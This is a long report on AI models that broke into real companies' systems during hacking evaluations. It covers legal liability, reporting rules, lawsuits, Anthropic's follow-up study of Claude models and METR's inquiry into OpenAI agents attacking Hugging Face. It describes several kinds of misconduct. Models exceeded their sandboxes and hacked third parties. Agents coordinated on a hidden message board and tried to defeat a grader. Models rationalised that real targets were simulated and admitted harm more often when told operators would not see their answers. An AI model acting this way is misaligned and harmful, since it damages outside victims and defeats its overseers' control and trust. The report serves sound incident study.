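Anthropic linked its approach to "a blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless postmortem, a common practice in software companies, reviewers look for the conditions behind a failure instead of someone to punish. An engineer who forgot a setting is more likely to say so if they won't be fired for it. This protects individuals inside a company, but it doesn't determine what the company owes people outside it. In American aviation, accident investigators look for causes rather than fault, and the law keeps their board's reports out of damages suits, but passengers' families can still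 sue the airline.

### How penetration testers settle this in advance

Penetration testers are security professionals whom companies pay to break into their systems. They face much the same problem as AI evaluators, since breaking into the wrong company's computers can be a crime. They deal with it partly by signing documents with the client before the test.

The most basic document is the client's written permission to attack certain systems, which is valid only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two employees of the security firm Coalfire who had entered a county courthouse at night. The state's judicial branch had hired them, but county officials disputed its right to authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

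No agreement between Anthropic and Irregular could have authorised an attack on an unrelated company. But as part of authorisation, a careful tester confirms that the client controls every domain and address on the target list. That check would probably have revealed the real website with the fictional company's name.

The agreement also defines the scope, including any systems the testers must leave alone. Human testers can read the agreement, but a model gets this information only from its prompt or the environment. Irregular's staff could have known exactly which machines were in scope without that information reaching Claude. When the tester is a model, the same limits have to appear in the contract, the prompt and the network settings.

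Rules of engagement specify which methods the testers may use, when they may work, how they should handle any data they find, and who they should call if something goes wrong. I think this document would have made the most difference here.

If the two companies had been required to write down whether the environment was online, who would confirm it and when, the disagreement that Axios's source described would have become clear before the first run.

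Stop conditions define when testers should break off a test. A human tester who ends up in a stranger's database should stop and phone the client. Opus 4.7 carried on in that situation, so when the tester is a model, a person or program outside it needs to enforce the stop conditions.

Indemnities and insurance determine who pays after an incident. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover certain losses of the other. The victim isn't bound by that promise and can still sue both companies, and the promise is only useful if the company that made it can pay. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. That is more than the $80 million of investment Irregular announced in 2025. Insurance can cover such a shortfall, but an insurer might dispute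 a claim for damage caused by a model whose safeguards the developer had deliberately switched off.

The contracts between Irregular and the developers are not public, so outsiders can't tell which of these terms they contained.

### Did anyone commit a crime?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A person who knowingly did what Opus 4.7 did would almost certainly have broken this law. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya reaches a similar conclusion about the Hugging Face attack. But prosecutors can't charge a model, and they would have to show that a person or company had the necessary intent. The companies say their staff meant Claude to attack simulated machines, which they were entitled to attack.

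One part of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a connection to outside networks could count as reckless.

However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must be intentional. In both cited cases, the defendant meant to reach other people's computers. In 1988, Robert Morris released a self-spreading program built to enter them, and Porsche sent a software update to its customers' cars. Irregular and the developers say they meant the models to stay inside the exercise.

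The recklessness argument fits UK AISI's July test somewhat better, because the Institute knew the models were online without their classifiers. But it had authorised them to attack only the simulated networks.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes between a user who tells an agent to hack someone, a user whose vague instructions lead to hacking, and an agent that does something nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Irregular's tests don't fit neatly into any of these categories. The models had instructions to hack and no stated limit on where to look, but the intended target was imaginary.

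Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, US courts can also treat someone as knowing a fact they deliberately avoided confirming. Forgetting to check a network doesn't qualify, but prosecutors would have a much stronger case if an engineer had warned that the environment was online and a manager had chosen not to look into it. Alston & Bird also consider ignored warnings and disabled safety controls relevant to intent. Every major developer has had a warning since July 2026, so the next such accident will be harder to excuse.

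As of 30 July, no court had decided a criminal CFAA case about autonomous hacking by an AI agent. President Trump directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, but the order creates no new offences.

British law is, if anything, harder to apply. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intends to gain access to a program or data and knows that the access is unauthorised, though they need not have a particular computer in mind. Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must again know that the act is unauthorised. Someone who honestly believed that the model could reach only a simulation therefore seems to have committed neither offence, however careless that belief was. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap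 here and asks whether releasing a harmful system negligently or recklessly should be a crime.

### Could the victims sue?

The CFAA also lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. But they have to prove a violation, so they run into the same problem with intent. The Act also rules out claims for negligent design of software, which would help a developer if the victim's only complaint were that somebody had built the model or the environment badly.

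One civil case shows that courts can apply existing rules to AI agents. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser had entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts with the customers' consent. The court granted a preliminary injunction, which was on hold pending appeal when Alston & Bird described the case. But Perplexity had allegedly continued after Amazon told it to stop, whereas nobody at Irregular or Anthropic is known to have realised that Claude was attacking a real company.

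Negligence looks more promising because it doesn't require intent. A victim would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

The evidence of carelessness is fairly strong. Anthropic has listed precautions that either company could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet. It also kept these tests on infrastructure with no access to its own sensitive systems or customer data, so it had evidently considered what a hacking model might do to its own computers. A victim could ask why nobody had made equally sure that the model couldn't reach anyone else's.

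The defendants could argue that they had reason to believe the environment was sealed and that no such accident was known before July. They could also point to the victims' weak passwords, though in many places this would only reduce the damages. The victims may find it hardest to prove a recoverable loss. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence claims between strangers. Deleted records might count as property damage, but the cost of replacing stolen credentials is less likely to.

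A victim would also have to decide whom to sue. A company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but there are exceptions for especially dangerous work and for the company's own carelessness in choosing or supervising the contractor. The victim could argue that attacking computers with an unrestricted model is especially dangerous, and could separately blame Anthropic for not checking the network. If a California court found both companies negligent, the victim could generally recover its full economic loss from either one and leave them to divide the cost.

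Since 1 January 2026, California has also barred defendants that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Anthropic developed Claude and Irregular arguably used it, so the rule could apply to both. Each could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or mainly the other's fault. The security company ImmuniWeb considers it unsettled whether the evaluator, the developer or both would be liable to the victims. Anthropic has warned more generally that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

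### Did anyone have to report the incidents?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

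- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

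None of these fits the break-ins from Irregular's environment. Nobody is known to have been hurt, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence. The deception clause covers only the developer's controls, so it might not apply to a model that fooled Irregular's monitors but not Anthropic's.

Even the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, was not reportable under California's SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency-services official, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta incidents had triggered the law. By then OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking California to strengthen it.

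SB 53 does not require an evaluator to report incidents unless it has itself trained a frontier model. The law lets developers and members of the public report incidents, so Irregular's staff could presumably do so voluntarily. The developer's 15-day reporting deadline starts to run only when an incident is discovered. If an evaluator found a serious incident and kept quiet, the developer might not learn that it had anything to report.

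New York's RAISE Act could not have applied, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, but lawmakers amended its definition of an incident to follow California's closely, so similar break-ins would probably not qualify. The broader version the legislature passed in 2025 included cases where a model autonomously did something no user had requested, if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Claude's attack on an unrelated company would have had a fair chance of meeting that definition. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

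The EU's rules come closest to covering these incidents. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so Opus 4.7's bulk download of user data might qualify if it included Europeans' data.

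The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more specific. Its signatories, who include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta, promise to file an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code expressly mentions cyberattacks. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so a report would have been due by 29 July. The account Anthropic published on 30 July did not mention one.

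The AI Act excludes testing before a model's release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. Meta's break-in happened before it released Muse Spark 1.1, and one of Anthropic's involved an internal research model. Both developers could argue that they were testing in a simulation. A regulator could reply that the conditions became real when the model entered a real company's database. Neither this question nor the meaning of "serious" in the code has been tested. Either way, the duty falls on the model's provider, not on Irregular.

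The organisations attacked may have had a clearer duty to report than the companies whose models attacked them. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that controls personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach. But at least two of the organisations that Claude attacked did not know about the breach.

### Lawsuits and investigations so far

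The main legal actions so far concern OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack. On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST relies on California's computer crime law and on the rule against blaming an autonomous AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It may also dispute LASST's right to sue, since the computer crime law gives that right to the owner or lessee of the computer or data.

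State attorneys general have also taken legal action. MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in September and sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

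California brought these claims under general laws on nuisance and unfair competition, which don't depend on SB 53's high threshold. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total only $200,000, so the injunction and the profits probably matter more. The fines could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every person misled.

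The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state might make a similar accusation against a developer that used someone else's flawed environment. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and the state would need comparable evidence about the developer or Irregular.

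Neither complaint names Irregular as a defendant. In early August, Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action and whether the police had been in touch, and none answered.

A victim that did sue would need the transcripts and network logs, which the developers and Irregular hold. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the computing power and the complete records of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web reported the demands in July. California says its subpoenas produced mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. The owner of a little-known website would have less leverage than Hugging Face or California.

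## What did closer study of the Claude incidents change?

Anthropic had the transcripts and the models, so it could restart a model partway through an attack, change its input, and check whether it continued. By September 2026, these experiments had changed the company's explanation of the break-ins.

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had been told in its prompt that everything was simulated, and hacking exercises often look realistic, so Anthropic thought Claude had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic admitted that Mythos 5 had gone further to publish its malicious package than a model ideally should, but accepted that it had believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped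 by itself when it realised its target was real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which followed on 9 September, attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment as well as to the open network. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

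A sealed network would have prevented the break-ins under either explanation. The difference matters if somebody leaves a network open again, because an honestly mistaken model should stop once the evidence is strong enough, but a model that interprets the evidence to suit its task may not.

### What the models wrote

Anthropic mainly studied the incidents by reading the chain of thought alongside the actions. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 clearly described incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1% of its actions. For 72% it treated the results as part of a simulation, and for 27% it didn't address the question. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took the scanners for scripted actors.

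Opus 4.7 found 433 users in the real company's database, described them as real, and looked for the flag among their names, so belief in a simulation doesn't explain what it did. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated either. It treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and never questioned whether it had permission to attack them. It used a password it found on one machine to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information.

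The chain of thought shows which reasons a model gave, but not whether those reasons caused its actions. The same sentences could come from a model that believed it was in a simulation or from one that found the idea convenient.

### The same evidence without the context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. Anthropic repeated the test with results from the period when the internal research model had debated whether its surroundings were real. Fresh copies judged 66% of that evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original run.

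So both models could recognise the evidence, and something in the context changed how they interpreted it. But that doesn't prove bias, because the context included a prompt saying there was no internet access. A reasonable person who trusted the prompt would also need more convincing.

How much more likely the real internet becomes depends on the evidence. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each realistic result is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Four independent results would together favour the real internet by 256 to 1, enough to outweigh the prompt, and Mythos 5 saw far more than four.

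A model can avoid this conclusion by supposing that the simulation is a perfect copy, which would produce the same results as the real thing. After about 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the internal research model decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. That idea is hard to refute, but it's very unlikely that anyone would build one for a hacking exercise.

### Questioning the models

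Anthropic also cut transcripts off at chosen points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the model's replies. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. This share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Evidence that the internet was real grew over the same period, so it can't explain the fall.

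The answers also depended on who Mythos 5 thought would read them. It admitted possible harm 13% of the time in general, but 27% when the question included a promise that its operators would not see the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2% without receiving any new information.

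By contrast, Opus 4.7 described the company as real in 89% of replies and claimed to have permission to access the system in 75%. It usually guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. But when Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had no permission.

These concessions are weaker evidence than they look, because the question about who had granted permission nearly stated the answer, and a model may agree with a human who seems to be correcting it. The same applies to the internal research model, which at least partly admitted bias in every reply after a questioner had pointed out its double standard. Anthropic found that small changes in wording could change the answers. When answers contradict each other, at least one was not an honest report of the model's beliefs, but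 the contradiction doesn't show which.

A model's stated intentions can also differ from its actions. In 225 of 300 replies, the internal research model wrote that it would not proceed if it were certain that its target was real. In 210 of those, it carried on with its task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

### Replaying the attacks with different evidence

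Resampling relies less on the model's account of itself. Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point, altered the evidence it saw and measured how its actions changed. If believing it was in a simulation had allowed Mythos 5 to attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common.

The strongest evidence against the July explanation comes from replays in which Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, just before Mythos 5 committed to its PyPI plan. With these signs, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, about as often as it did without them.

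Mythos 5 was not completely indifferent, however. When a line in the output plainly stated that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its behavior can still fairly be called reckless, because when it was less certain, it went ahead despite a substantial risk of harming real people.

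Opus 4.7 responded more to being told that access was not permitted than to evidence that the company was real. It engaged with the real company's site in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading the site rather than attacking it. A firm note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

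The internal research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, turned out to be partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions, and would probably stop eventually, but after doing more damage. If its decisions were closely correlated, a model that failed to stop early might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which is the case.

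The evidence still affected this model's behavior. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, but it always backed off when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real.

Resampling can show that a particular change to the transcript affects the model's behaviour. It is less useful for estimating how often a model would misbehave from a fresh start, because the replays begin when the model is already partway towards an attack. In longer replays, another Claude model also had to invent the computers' responses. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will distort every rate, but should affect comparisons between conditions much less.

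### Looking at internal activity

These methods do not show whether Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote, so Anthropic looked for signs of doubt in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary English. At 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the descriptions indicated a real environment 44 times (19%). A second tool compares activations with those that usually precede particular words. It found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions when the model called its surroundings simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text.

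The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, so a description of a "real" network may not reflect any information in the model. It also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing". That could mean the model was rationalising, but Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that would let it continue, so the autoencoder may just have described the text.

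The results for the internal research model were weaker. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 replies where the model said it would stop and then carried on. Anthropic found no reliable sign in replies where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If those were the other 15 replies to the same question, the comparison is weak evidence of a difference, because 15 replies would contain no cases about half the time even if the rate were also about 5%.

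Anthropic treats these findings as weakly suggestive. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it bases its case for biased reasoning mainly on the questioning and the comparison with fresh copies.

### Replication in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built repeatable scenarios. An AI auditor simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In the main scenario, the model faced a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action by the model, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another scenario gave the models ordinary coding work that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of a sandbox.

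| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempted sandbox escape in coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. But in the hacking task they did no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in April or later. This suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, rather than that Claude models were steadily improving. The improvement is clearer in the sandbox results. However, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to attempt an escape, although Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in Anthropic's own figures.

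The hacking results are hard to apply to the real world because the environment really was a simulation. In every run with severe harm, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake. In about three-quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The rate of harm is therefore the product of two quantities:

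$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{concludes fake}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{concludes fake})$$

Two models could both score 30% if one called the situation fake in 90% of runs and did harm in a third of those, while the other called it fake in a third of runs and did harm in 90% of those. Judging which would be more dangerous on the real internet requires knowing how often each mistakes real systems for fake ones. A simulation can't measure this, because a model that calls it fake is right. A lower score might mean that a model is more careful, or only that it mistook the simulation for reality.

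Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5, and did severe harm less often when they reached that conclusion. The second difference is more reassuring because it can't be explained by the models failing to notice the simulation. The absolute rates may be too high, since the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and its simulated people wrote like an AI. The behaviour is still a reasonable cause for concern, because in the PyPI incident Mythos 5 was just as willing to act on its false belief that nothing was real.

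Anthropic also placed the newer models at decision points in the original transcripts, which contained evidence from the real internet. Opus 5 always declined to take the next step in Mythos 5's attack but almost never declined to continue the internal research model's attack. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining about 75% to 85% of the time in each of the three incidents. However, these tests covered only one turn, and the newer models took over after another model had chosen a direction.

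### A possible cause in training

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it found a decision that probably made it worse. It had trained two versions of the model. One had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The other had no such practice, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

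At the time, Anthropic had weak evidence that the impossible tasks made models lazy. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from halfway through training and trained it with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. But the experiment doesn't show that the original, narrower set of tasks would have prevented the PyPI attack. Biased reasoning also doesn't fully explain the harm, because Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had slightly worse bias scores than Mythos 5 but took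 severely harmful action far less often in the replication.

Training in simulations may also have contributed. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 recognised that a website or application was simulated and used this to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. This became less common as training continued, but Anthropic suspects that so much experience of simulations makes its models assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

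### Was it the models or the environment?

In August, before Anthropic published these results, Irregular wrote that the shared-name incident revealed nothing "particularly notable" about any specific model. It reasoned that most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. This is a good argument about capability, because guessing a weak password doesn't require an exceptional model, and models from several developers attacked outside systems during Irregular's tests.

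A model that can break in won't necessarily do so, though. When Anthropic placed different models at the point where Opus 4.7 had found the real company, Opus 4.7 declined to continue about 17% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82%. Irregular's argument also doesn't cover the PyPI attack, where Mythos 5 spent more than a thousand actions trying to get its package online.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) places the problem in the evaluation supply chain, since all four incidents came from one partner's environment. That explains why the models could reach real companies, but not why Mythos 5 carried on after writing that its target might be real. Anthropic needed to fix both problems, and a perfectly sealed test would have hidden the second until the model met a similar situation elsewhere.

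The September assessment left part of the July account unchanged. Anthropic still found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide evidence. It described the incidents as more severe cases of behaviour it had already reported, rather than a new kind of misalignment. Anthropic was judging models it trained and sells, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

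### METR's investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

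Anthropic found the January break-in while gathering transcripts for METR, before the investigation began. The company had assembled its records more completely because it expected an outside review.

METR had not published its findings on the Claude incidents by late November 2026. Its list of updates, as of 23 November, contains no report on them. The list is incomplete, since it omits METR's Hugging Face investigation, but the press had not reported any findings either. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. In October and November, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one of them by Jurkovic and colleagues, and the study by METR staff working inside the company. None of these investigated the break-ins.

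Anthropic has released a transcript of the PyPI attack, so outsiders can check some of its reasoning without METR, including whether Mythos 5 ignored obvious signs that it was on the real internet. But they can't examine the model's activations or repeat Anthropic's replays on the same systems. METR could test whether differently worded questions or different graders produce the same results, and could look more closely at the three Opus 4.7 runs that Anthropic studied less. It could also study the January incident in detail, which Anthropic has not yet done.

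## What did METR establish about the Hugging Face intrusion?

On 26 August 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, METR published an investigation of another break-in, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The attack happened during a test that OpenAI ran itself, on its own machines, so no partner's network could be blamed. The case therefore shows what outsiders can find out about a failure that began entirely inside a developer.

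### What happened in July

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the public set of exploit-writing challenges, to measure the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it called the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. OpenAI had trained HPIM to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release it. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task in its own sandbox, with the cyber safeguards off. None was supposed to reach the internet or the other agents.

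However, the sandboxes could all fetch software from one shared internal service. Agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another there, and that a flaw in the service let them reach the internet. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed online. According to OpenAI, agents then ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to one of its computer clusters, and downloaded four private code repositories.

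Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack with its own models on 20 July, after an alert about something else its agents were doing.

### Three people and six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who joined them under contract. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

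The two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigators to answer. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, and whether they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour.

The investigators' evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, with the full chains of thought, and a copy of the agents' message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if the average were only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the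 investigators checked what they could by hand.

### What the agents were after

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

OpenAI had revealed the message board on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference. Cotra noted in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that the investigators had been working for a week by then. Their main addition to the public account was an explanation of why the agents did it.

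Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way (its creators estimate 30–40%), and agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Early reports described the attack as an attempt to get the best possible score on a test, according to Common Dreams. That was true, but it suggested that the agents were looking for the answers, which they could already produce.

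The agents could have passed by submitting the flag, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only that. But the published ExploitGym paper had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by another route. They spent days trying to defeat this transcript check, which OpenAI had not switched on. They went to Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could contain clues about how the scorer worked.

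The evidence for this motive is decent but not conclusive. The investigators had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or in other agents' records. When the analysts had to choose a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. Nobody had time to check the classifications carefully.

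The difference matters for prevention because a developer can secure the answers to a test, but agents trying to find out how they are graded have a reason to attack any system that might contain that information.

Agents also helped one another even when this harmed their own runs. One long-running agent sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters to find agents that were nearly out of budget and persuade them to try experiments that would probably ruin their runs. An agent with a large budget left hesitated over one of these requests, then wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training to collaborate might explain such behaviour, but the investigators had no mandate to look into it.

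In the 10 to 30 transcripts that the AI analysts checked for whether agents thought attacking Hugging Face was part of the task, none concluded that it was, and agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic's first explanation of the Claude incidents, that the models mistook real systems for part of an exercise, therefore doesn't fit the Hugging Face intrusion.

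A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and refused to join. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and a second agent vetoed the idea because it would have meant manipulating a real person. The agent that vetoed it had itself found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

The investigators scanned all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none of them did.

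### How the findings grew

The first set of data that OpenAI supplied would have supported a much thinner report.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board data | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000 entries, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | 1.2 million entries | What kinds of message agents sent and how they treated ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
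| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | The order of events, the large joint projects and the falsified records |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which is why they come to only about 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much they were missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three, or 20%. Because the sample was small, the 95% Wilson interval is wide, from about 7% to 45%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, found the writers of 25%, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

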